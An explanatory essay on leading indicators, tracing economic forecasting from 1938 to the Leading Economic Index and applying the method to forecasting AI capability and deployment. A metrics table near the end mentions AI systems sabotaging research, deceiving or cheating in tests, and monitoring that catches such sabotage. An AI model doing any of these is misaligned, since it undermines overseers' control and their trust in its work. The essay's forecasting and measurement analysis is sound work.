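# Leading indicators of AI capability and deployment: how to build and test them, and how they lose predictive power

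## What a leading indicator is

A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to change before the thing one wants to forecast. Economists have used them since at least the 1930s to forecast recessions and recoveries. Their methods for choosing, checking and combining indicators can be adapted to questions about artificial intelligence, such as how soon AI systems will be able to do some new kind of work, or when many firms will start to use them.

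Building permits are a typical leading indicator. In most American towns a builder needs a permit before starting work on a new house, so the permit enters the statistics first, and the foundations, site wages and finished house follow over the next months. A forecaster can therefore start estimating next season's building by counting this season's permits. RTTNews' *U.S. Leading Economic Index Unexpectedly Falls In October Amid Fewer Building Permits* (2026) put American permits in October 2026 at their weakest level since May 2020, early in the pandemic. A forecaster would take that as a warning that construction might slow in the following months.

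Here construction work is the **target series**, the series whose shifts the forecaster wants to predict. A **shift** is a dated change in that series, either a crossing of a set level or a lasting change in its growth rate. Permits lead this target, hours worked on building sites move with it (a coincident indicator), and the number of completed homes lags behind it. These labels depend on the target, so completed homes may well be a leading indicator for someone forecasting furniture sales.

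**Lead time** is the time between an indicator's signal and the shift it predicts. If building permits start falling in March and construction starts falling in July, the lead time is four months. A **false alarm** is a signal that is not followed by a shift within a stated period. The period is necessary because a recession will eventually follow any warning of one.

Building permits can also give false alarms. *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals* (Mitchell and Burns, 1938) describes a very sharp rise in American permits in the spring of 1929, when New York City builders were rushing to file plans for apartment houses and hotels before a new housing law limited their height. Without New York, the figures showed a sizable decline. A forecaster who predicted a national building boom from the total would have been badly wrong, even though the permit count was accurate.

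### The list of 1938

The method goes back to December 1937, when the American economy was in a sharp contraction. A public agency asked the National Bureau of Economic Research, which had spent years studying business cycles, which statistics were most likely to give some sign that a contraction was nearing its end (Moore, 1961, *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals and Recessions*). Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns, two of the Bureau's economists, responded with a list of such statistics.

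They began with 487 monthly and quarterly series. A recovery spreads through an economy over a year or more, so they first had to choose a reference date for each past recovery. They read the trade and financial press of each period, checked the opinions there against the statistics, and chose the month around which the upturns in many activities clustered. Then they removed the seasonal pattern from each series, marked its turning points, and counted the months between those and the reference dates. Seventy-one series had kept fairly consistent timing, whether early, late or close to the reference date. They screened these more closely and kept twenty-one.

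The figures below, all from Mitchell and Burns, give an idea of what they found.

| Series | Average lead at recoveries | Range of timing | Cycles covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liabilities of failed businesses (inverted: a fall is the good sign) | 9 months | 17 months early to 6 months late | 12 |
| Dow Jones industrial share prices | 7 months | 18 months early to same month | 10 |
| Residential building contracts | 4 months | 9 months early to same month | 4 |
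| Average hours worked | 4 months | 7 months early to same month | 3 |
| Factory employment | none | 2 months early to 1 month late | 5 |

In these five rows, the series with the longest average leads also have the most scattered timing. Factory employment gave no advance warning, but Mitchell and Burns kept it on the short list because its timing was so regular that it could confirm a recovery other series had signalled. They also described an ideal indicator, which no series they examined fully matched. It would cover half a century or longer, lead every recovery by the same interval (three months, or better, six), and move smoothly enough that every change of direction meant something. Its swings would be easy to recognise and would give some idea of the size of the coming change, and there would be good reason to expect it to keep behaving as it had.

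A four-month lead in such a table also gave a forecaster at the time less than four months' warning. Monthly statistics describe the economy of a month or two ago. Most of the series kept the same direction for only two or three months at a time, so a single rise during a slump could be noise or the start of a recovery, and the forecaster had to wait for more readings to find out. Mitchell and Burns thought there was a fair chance that a series with a good record of early turns had "merely historical value". The figures can also be revised. In October 2026 the Conference Board, a business research group in New York, put September's rise in its index of current economic activity at 0.3%, according to RISMedia's *Forward-Looking Indicators Stay Flat in September* (2026). A month later RTTNews gave September's rise as 0.1%.

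The list got its first real test almost at once, when the recovery began in June 1938, a month after the Bureau published it. Moore later checked how the twenty-one series had done. He could match a peak and a trough in every one to the recession of 1937–38, and on the whole their upturns clustered a few months before the recovery. That is a good result, though Moore noted that failures are less likely when a contraction is that sharp. Some individual series departed from their usual timing. Residential building contracts turned up six months before the recovery, a longer lead than their average. Passenger-car production, which had never been late at an earlier recovery, was two months late, and wholesale prices, which had led by three months on average, turned fourteen months late. Eight of the twenty-one had also gone through an extra contraction in 1933–35, while business in general was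 expanding.

The best-known American descendant of the list is the Leading Economic Index, which the Conference Board publishes every month. It is a **composite index**: one number made by putting several indicators on a common scale and averaging them. Each of those indicators is a **component**. The index still had ten of them in October 2026, as RISMedia reported, and The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Declined in September*, a release of October 2024, names them:

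- average weekly hours in manufacturing
- average weekly initial claims for unemployment insurance, meaning first applications by people who have lost a job
- manufacturers' new orders for consumer goods and materials
- the ISM Index of New Orders, which comes from a survey of purchasing managers
- manufacturers' new orders for capital goods such as machinery, leaving out defense goods and aircraft
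- building permits for new private housing units
- the S&P 500 index of share prices
- the Leading Credit Index, the Board's own measure of conditions in credit markets
- the interest rate spread, which is the rate on ten-year Treasury bonds less the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the US central bank steers
- average consumer expectations for business conditions

Share prices, working hours and housing were already on the 1938 list, but much else has changed. The Conference Board's *Calculating the Composite Indexes* reports that the Board replaced three of the ten components in 2012 because the structure of the American economy had changed over several decades. In 1938, Mitchell and Burns had already left out railroad purchases, which once led recoveries strongly but had stopped doing so. They also pointed out that a study made thirty or forty years earlier could not have included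 automobiles.

### Why a series moves early

The fact that a series has led in the past is weak evidence on its own that it will lead again, particularly when the record covers only three or four cycles. Knowing why the series should move first helps a great deal, and there are four common reasons why a series would.

In the simplest case, the series records an earlier step in the same process. Permits come before construction because builders have to get them first. The lead lasts about as long as the process takes, which limits how far ahead the indicator can predict. The indicator fails when people take the earlier step for an unrelated reason, as the New York builders did, or take it and go no further.

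New orders are stronger evidence than permits, which only allow a builder to go ahead. A factory that orders a machine has promised to pay for it, although buyers do cancel, and the supplier's work on the order will show up later in production figures. Three of the ten components above measure new orders, and the longer table of 1938 also included orders of oak flooring, with an average lead of four months.

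Share prices tend to move before the economy does because they reflect expectations. In the standard theory, which *Forecasting Output and Inflation* (Stock and Watson, 2003) sets out in a review of financial indicators, a share's price reflects the discounted profits that investors expect from it. Investors who come to expect a bad year sell before it arrives. The consumer survey also measures expectations. But people's expectations can be wrong, or gloomy for reasons that have little to do with output. According to RISMedia, consumer expectations persistently dragged on the Leading Economic Index between March and September 2026, while the index as a whole rose by 0.6%.

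Other indicators lead because they measure a part of the system that adjusts faster than the rest. When orders fall, a manufacturer can cancel overtime this week. Dismissing people takes longer, costs more, and is hard to undo if business picks up again, so weekly hours tend to fall before layoffs begin. In a recovery, lengthening the working week is easier than hiring, so hours tend to rise first. The 1938 figures fit this explanation. On average, hours turned up four months before the general recovery, while factory employment turned up with it. The record for hours covered only three cycles, so much of the case for using them as a leading indicator depends on the explanation.

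Real indicators often mix these reasons. The interest rate spread seems to reflect expectations, but it may also partly reflect a cause that is already at work. The usual explanation, which Stock and Watson report, is that when a central bank tightens policy, short-term rates rise relative to long-term ones, and the high short-term rates then slow the economy.

An indicator need not cause what it predicts. If a town stamped a thousand extra permits tomorrow, it would not get a thousand extra houses, because permits and houses both normally result from builders' decisions to build. A forecaster needs an indicator with **predictive power**, which is how much it improves a forecast over the one made without it. Many series can be forecast tolerably well from their own recent past, so an indicator is useful only if it improves on that forecast. Economists usually test for this with "Granger causality",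 a misleading name because the test checks whether one series helps to forecast another and cannot establish that the first causes the second.

The difference matters because an indicator with no direct causal link to an outcome can stop predicting it while still appearing sound. The interest rate spread was measured the same way before and after 1985, but Stock and Watson cite several studies that found it predicted American economic activity less well afterward.

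### Why combine several indicators

Every series on the 1938 list had failed in some respect, but not all at the same time or for the same reason, so it is safer to use many. Mitchell and Burns thought it unsafe to judge the state of business from one series or a few, and advised using many with good records from a wide range of activities. The range is as important as the number, because ten series that all depended on New York builders would have gone wrong together in 1929.

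Mitchell and Burns did not know whether an index made from the best series would do better than any single one. Later evidence favours combining, with some limits. Stock and Watson tested up to 43 candidate predictors, mostly asset prices, in each of seven rich countries, using data from 1959 to 1999. An indicator that forecast well in one period often did poorly in the next, and they concluded that such instability was normal. Simple combinations, such as the median of the forecasts from the individual indicators, seemed to avoid the worst of this instability. Stock and Watson combined forecasts, whereas a composite index combines the indicators themselves, but the reasoning is similar because errors peculiar to one series partly cancel.

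Averaging ten components kept the Leading Economic Index almost flat in September 2026. Five of them, led by the interest rate spread and weekly hours, pushed it up, while a large fall in consumer expectations pulled it down. Someone following only the consumer survey would have seen a much worse outlook than someone following only weekly hours. A combined index can still give false alarms. In September 2024 the index met The Conference Board's rule for an imminent recession while the Board itself expected moderate growth.

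### The same terms applied to AI

Forecasters of AI may want to predict capability or deployment. **Capability** is what an AI system can do when tested, such as correctly solving a set of programming problems it has never seen. **Deployment** is the use of AI systems in real work and products, such as a bank's programmers using a model to write part of its payment software. The two can change at quite different times, since a firm may need new contracts, security checks and trained staff before it can use what a laboratory has already demonstrated. A capability score could be the target series for one forecaster and a leading indicator of deployment for another.

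The other distinction concerns what people do with the indicator. A **monitored indicator** is one that decision-makers watch and may act on. Building permits are monitored if a central bank may lower interest rates because permits have fallen. If the bank does so and construction holds up, a sound warning can be recorded as a false alarm. A **managed indicator** is one whose reading someone deliberately tries to move. A public test of AI models is managed if a developer trains its model on similar questions in order to publish a higher score. If the score rises but the ability it is meant to measure does not, the developer has gamed the test. Goodhart's law, the claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once it is used for control, covers much of this. An indicator can be monitored without being managed, but the more that depends on the reading, the more reason someone has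 to try to move it.

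## Deciding which AI shift the index should predict

Before looking at any results, the builder of an index of AI indicators has to specify the data series it should predict, the size of shift that counts, and the period within which the shift must follow a signal. Otherwise, nobody can test the index. Suppose it jumps in January and the builder announces that AI is about to speed up. In May a company releases a much better model, and a year later a survey shows more offices using AI. The builder could claim either event as a success, and if neither had happened, could still ask for more time.

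Economists settled most of this for business cycles long ago. Economies repeatedly contract and recover, and the National Bureau of Economic Research publishes the months in which American business activity peaked and bottomed out, so anyone with a new index can check it against those dates. Mitchell and Burns could compare one of their series with twelve past recoveries.

AI has no such list. Forecasters usually track capability by the best score any model has reached so far, which cannot fall when a weaker model comes out. AI research went through slumps in earlier decades, known as AI winters, but the measurements forecasters use today start long after them.

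Even when a series only rises, a forecaster can date both kinds of shift by identifying when the series crosses a set level and when its slope changes lastingly.

### Both kinds of shift on one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a good series to try this on. It combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for AI models, into one scale. A single benchmark separates good models from better ones only for a while, because early models get nearly every question wrong and later ones get nearly every question right. Epoch AI therefore includes both easy and hard benchmarks in the index.

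The stitching relies on models that have taken more than one test. Say model A scores 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, while model B has taken only the hard test and scored 50%. From A's two scores one can estimate how much harder the second test is, and so roughly how B would have done on the first. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index of mathematics questions:

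P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, one more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. Epoch finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) gets 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) gets 150. The points have no meaning outside that scale, and a score of 160 doesn't mark any particular change in what a model can do.

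The table shows when the record passed each multiple of five, using the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Level | First public model to reach it | Release date | Months since previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | – |
| 135 | o1-preview and o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 2.8 |
| 140 | o1 | 17 December 2024 | 3.2 |
| 145 | o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 3.9 |
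| 150 | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 3.7 |
| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 4.1 |
| 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 4.4 |

Since late 2024, crossings have come about every four months, and extending a straight trend line would have predicted most of the seven. An indicator that rose before each one would have added very little.

Crossing dates can also change when Epoch recalculates the scores. In its December 2025 data, Gemini 3 Pro had a score of 153.99, which would have made it the first model to pass 153.5, on 18 November. In the September 2026 data, its score is 153.06, and the first crossing moves to 11 December. A test of an index should therefore use real-time data, meaning the figures available at the time, for both the target and the indicators.

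A change of slope is more worth predicting because extending a straight line will miss it, but it is also much harder to date. Epoch AI looked for one among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 had set a new record. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to those 17 points and tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend between them. In the best fit, the bend fell on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The later rate is about 85% faster, though Epoch's summary gives the increase as 90%.

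Epoch then repeated the fit on random resamples of the data to see how much the answer depended on a few models. The middle 90% of the results ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up, and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend. So capability on this index probably started rising faster, but the date is uncertain across a 17-month range. An indicator that signalled the change in January 2024 may have been three months early or ten months late. Epoch published the finding in December 2025, twenty months after the estimated bend.

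There may not have been a bend. In April 2026 Epoch compared eight curves by how well each predicted scores that had not been used to fit it. On ECI and two other measures, the best was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and one for all other models. That would put the change at September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, and if progress followed one of those, there is no turning date for an indicator to predict.

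The choice of series also matters. A fourth measure, built from the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can grade the answers and developers can train models on the grades. The claim that AI sped up in 2024 therefore applies to some target series and may be false of others. At best, it gives an index builder one past event, which is far too few for the statistical tests economists use.

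### METR's time horizon and its upper limit

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in a unit that is easier to picture, the length of task a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task. It then fits a curve to the successes and failures, which one can write as

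P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and the model usually finishes sooner. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks used to measure horizons are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking. For computer work that depends on vision, METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

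Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the trend is usually described by its doubling time, and a lasting change in doubling time is a change of slope. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and thought it might have shortened since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's earlier chart. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives 3.6 months for the November 2026 version, a second-hand figure from The Information. In a year, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold with a doubling time of seven months, eightfold with four months, and tenfold with 3.6 months. The seven-month figure includes the slower early years, so a target based on doubling times has to specify the period. Epoch also looked for a change of slope in METR's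 series and found one in October 2024, six months after the one in ECI.

In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Estimating a 30-hour horizon requires many tasks of about that length or longer, including some that the model fails. The set METR had used since January 2026 contained 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). The previous set had only 14 tasks that long, so METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on that set was imprecise. It was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to over twenty.

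METR replaced the chart on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that the new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week. Models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

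An index builder who had chosen the time horizon as a target in early 2026 would thus have had no reliable readings above 16 hours from May to November, and then readings from a different set of tasks. A jump between the two series could come from better models or from the new tasks. To join the two series, the builder needs scores for the same models on both sets of tasks.

The ceiling on an ordinary benchmark is easier to miss. As models approach full marks, their scores level off even if the models keep improving, so a builder watching for a change of slope can record a slowdown that never happened. Leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release, according to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

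### Capability, deployment and effects on society

Sarma and colleagues also separate three stages that forecasts often run together:

- **Capability existence:** some AI system can do the thing, most likely inside the company that developed it.
- **Operational deployment:** widely used products or working routines include the capability.
- **Societal transformation onset:** AI begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a significant scale.

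The gaps between these shifts can be long. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI, because companies can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

One index cannot serve all three stages because nobody knows the delays between them in advance. Suppose an index correctly signals a new capability six months ahead, and firms then take three years to adopt it. If the index is meant to predict deployment within one year, that signal counts as a false alarm. A four-year warning period would count it as correct, but over four years some shift will follow almost any signal.

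The choice of target can shift expert forecasts by decades. In one survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

AI can also improve faster on tests than at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's internal data on real tasks, where the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program can mark them. If he is right, an index that predicts METR's horizon well could still be a poor guide to what firms get done with AI.

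Capability is also hard to date from outside, because a company may have a model for months before releasing it. METR spent nearly three months in 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own benchmark index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to models that Anthropic had not yet released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that on public models alone one could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better ones faster.) Outsiders cannot check the internal figure, because Anthropic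 removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

Suppose a laboratory's model reaches a given capability level in March and the public gets it in September. An indicator that signals in June gives three months' warning to a firm waiting to buy the model, but it is three months late for a government worried about what the laboratory can do with the model before release. Most builders will have to use release dates because they have nothing else, but they should say so when they define the target.

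### Two targets written out

For capability, a builder can define a change in slope as the crossing of a threshold by freezing the current trend and measuring how far new scores are from it. Epoch's September 2026 trend rises by 14 points a year and reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% range for the next record of about 166 to 176. A score 7 points above the trend line would fall just outside that range. If progress became 50% faster, the record would take about a year to get 7 points above the line, so this target gives a clear date for the change but with some delay.

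For deployment, a simple level is enough, such as the share of firms that report using AI in the US Census Bureau's regular survey. Builders could reasonably choose different thresholds and periods from those below, as long as they keep them fixed once testing starts.

| | Capability target | Deployment target |
|---|---|---|
| Series | Best ECI score among released models | Share of US firms that report using AI in the Census Bureau's survey |
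| Shift | Score at least 7 points above the frozen trend, and still so six months later | Share 10 percentage points above its starting value, in two successive readings |
| Date of the shift | Release of the first model to reach that distance | Publication of the first of the two readings |
| Warning period | Signal 3 to 12 months before the shift | Signal 6 to 18 months before the shift |
| Data | Scores as first published | Shares as first published |
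| If the measure changes | Score the same models on both versions before joining them | Start a new series if the question changes |

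## Indicators that may move before AI capability

Forecasting the capability target above requires indicators that move three to twelve months before the record ECI score departs from its trend. Most candidates come from the steps in building a model. Companies test ideas on small models, secure chips, train the model for months and release it some time after that. Each step produces evidence that a forecaster could measure, but outsiders often find it only when the model is released.

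### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, which usually makes it better. A forecaster who knew the size of a large run on the day it began would have several months' warning of the resulting model. Training compute also has a long record, with growth of four- to fivefold a year since 2010 according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025.

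Steady growth in compute can explain steady progress, but compute can predict a change in the rate of progress only if its own growth speeds up or slows down first. Around April 2024, when ECI began rising faster according to Epoch's best fit, the compute used to train the best models was growing slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If their compute had grown fivefold a year, as it did for the very largest runs, it would have reached about 56 times GPT-4's by the end of that period.

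The largest runs did not always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used far more compute than the leading models but did not clearly outperform them. A forecaster who tracked the largest run was therefore following the wrong models, but tracking the compute of the best models might have led them to predict a slowdown just as progress sped up.

### Why GPT-5 broke the pattern

OpenAI used to raise training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed some 10^27 FLOP for its first stage of training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though the numbers are uncertain. GPT-5 was still better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

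Developers train models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In post-training, the developer adapts the model for particular uses, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training a much better use of money.

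In a rough example from Epoch, a GPT-4.5-sized model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training gives equal performance after $20 million of pre-training. Total training cost falls from $202 million to $22 million, so a forecaster tracking it would have seen a drop of almost 90% with no loss of capability.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But Epoch thinks this would have taken more experiments, training data and time than the company had, at a time when Anthropic's models were ahead of its own at coding.

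Final-run compute lost predictive power because OpenAI found a way to train a better model with less of it, not because anyone was trying to move the indicator. Railroad purchases had similarly stopped leading American recoveries by 1938. The break may be temporary. By one estimate that Epoch cites, developers could scale this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would soon make up a large part of total training compute. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. A component that stops predicting for a year or two and then recovers is hard to weight in an index.

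Total research compute, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, would have been a more reliable indicator than final-run compute alone. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 on this measure. But a yearly total is hard to tie to one model or release date, as is capital spending on chips and data centres.

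Even the definition of a model's total compute is unsettled. If a developer trains a small model on text written by a large one, the small model's total could include or exclude the large model's compute. An index builder has to pick one rule and apply it consistently.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. If reaching a benchmark score took 10^25 FLOP last year and takes half that now, efficiency has doubled. It could lead capability because researchers usually find better methods in small experiments before using them in large models.

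Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ considerably. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models, with an interval of five to fourteen. The equivalent yearly gains are 1.7-fold for images and 2.8-fold for language (range 1.8 to 5.3). The tenfold saving in pre-training that Epoch attributes to reasoning methods is larger than any of these yearly rates, but Epoch calls the figure rough and dependent on the benchmark.

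Forecasters often multiply compute by efficiency to get "effective compute", so these differences compound each year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, effective compute grows about 66-fold in two years at the low end of the published interval for language and about 560-fold at the high end.

Epoch AI also cites a tenfold or greater yearly fall in the cost of running a model. This figure doesn't belong in the same series because it concerns use rather than training and can reflect cheaper chips.

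Timing is the bigger problem for outsiders, who must infer efficiency from the scores and estimated compute of released models. When a better method raises a new model's score, measured efficiency and ECI rise on the same day, so the indicator is coincident. A developer's record of small experiments would show the gain earlier. Some companies have begun to keep such measurements, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report lists these measurements among the indicators most worth collecting and easiest to collect.

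### Extrapolating from small models

Developers use small models to predict how well a large one will perform before they pay to train it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its **training loss** is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The loss on a single word is 1.39 if the model gave that word a probability of 25%, and 0.69 if it gave 50%.

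Loss falls in a regular way as compute grows, as Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A common form of such a scaling law is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is compute, and A and α come from fitting the curve to real models. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above E. A developer can train several small models, fit the curve, and read off the expected loss of a model a thousand times larger. The lead is however long the large model takes to train and release, perhaps six months to a year.

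Outsiders can sometimes do the same with public models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Meta released them within eight months of each other, so differences in efficiency should have been small. tmychow extended their trend to GPT-4.5, which used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and found that GPT-4.5 performed as well as predicted or better.

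Pre-training still gave the return that the scaling law predicted when GPT-5 came out with less of it, because developers had found larger gains elsewhere. A forecaster who relied on that law would have been about right on GPT-4.5 but would have missed the reasoning models.

The law also predicts loss, and few people care about loss for its own sake. Getting from loss to task performance takes a second step, and this one is less regular. Imagine a programming job with 20 steps, all of which must be right:

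| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole job |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If successive models improve steadily at the single steps of a job, their scores on the whole job will stay near zero for a long time and then rise very fast. Forecasters can fit an S-shaped curve to the job scores, but only after the scores have started to rise. Epoch AI finds that performance tends to improve predictably with scale once models have begun to make real progress on a task, and it limits its forecasts to benchmarks that have reached that point. When every model still scores near zero on a task, there is no curve to extend, and a breakthrough in method can raise scores without warning.

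### First successes on very hard tests

When a model first solves a few problems on a test where no earlier model had solved any, scores on that test have probably started to rise along an S-curve. These first successes are easy to observe, and they come before the ability is reliable enough for much practical use.

The time between models' first successes on a test and their saturation of it is probably getting shorter, so those successes give less warning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Progress was slower on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, close to the level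 of human experts. The comparison is loose because the two tests measure different things, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also finds that models now saturate tests within months that their designers meant to last for years.

A first success can also be a fluke. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of solving it at least once. A company with a large budget could therefore report a first success well before a company with a small budget that uses the same model. Whoever builds the indicator should fix the number of attempts and require success on several problems.

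A test may also be easier than it looks. FrontierMath contains mathematics problems up to research level, many with numerical answers so that a computer can mark them. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, acknowledges that models may reach some of these answers by brute force, which would make the scores overstate their reasoning. Models may also have seen the questions in training. If the test is part of ECI, a first success also raises the index it is meant to predict, so the builder should choose tests from outside ECI.

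To track research ability, Toner and colleagues suggest testing models on four increasingly advanced skills: engineering, conducting experiments, proposing ideas, and setting the direction of a research programme. The time models take to progress from one skill to the next might help predict when they will reach the last. In January 2026, however, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the last two skills, and they thought that evidence of progress in them might appear only shortly before full automation.

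### AI that does AI research

AI systems that help build better AI systems could cause faster progress as well as signal it. Sarma and colleagues consider this the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. A forum post from around the start of 2025, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, also puts it first. Its author was unsure whether anyone outside the leading laboratories could see this indicator, so he or she then turned to others.

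*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed fourteen metrics to make the automation of AI research easier to see. Some track how much research AI does or how fast AI improves. Others track oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research, and are less useful for forecasting capability.

| Metric | What it records | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research evaluations | AI scores on tasks such as replicating papers | Automation, progress |
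| 2. Human–AI comparisons | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Automation, progress, oversight |
| 3. Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that monitoring catches | Oversight |
| 4. Misalignment evaluations | Tendency to sabotage, deceive or cheat in tests | Oversight |
| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed score | Automation, progress |
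| 6. Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of their productivity gains | Automation, progress, oversight |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Automation, oversight |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on each kind of work | Automation, oversight |
| 9. Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-written work, by level of review | Oversight |
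| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Oversight |
| 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Automation, progress, oversight |
| 12. Use of compute | Division of compute among research activities | Automation |
| 13. Capital share | Compute as a share of research spending | Automation |
| 14. Permission lists | Actions AI may take with or without human approval | Automation, oversight |

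Each of these indicators has weaknesses. Benchmark tasks are tidier than real research, and developers may report only their good results. Headcount lags because a company can stop relying on its researchers long before it stops employing them. Staff can misjudge how much AI helps. Most field studies of programmers that Epoch AI reviewed in 2025 found gains of 20% to 70%, but a particularly careful one found that AI slowed developers by about 20%. All of these studies tested older tools, so they are weaker evidence of the gains from current models than of how uncertain such measurements are.

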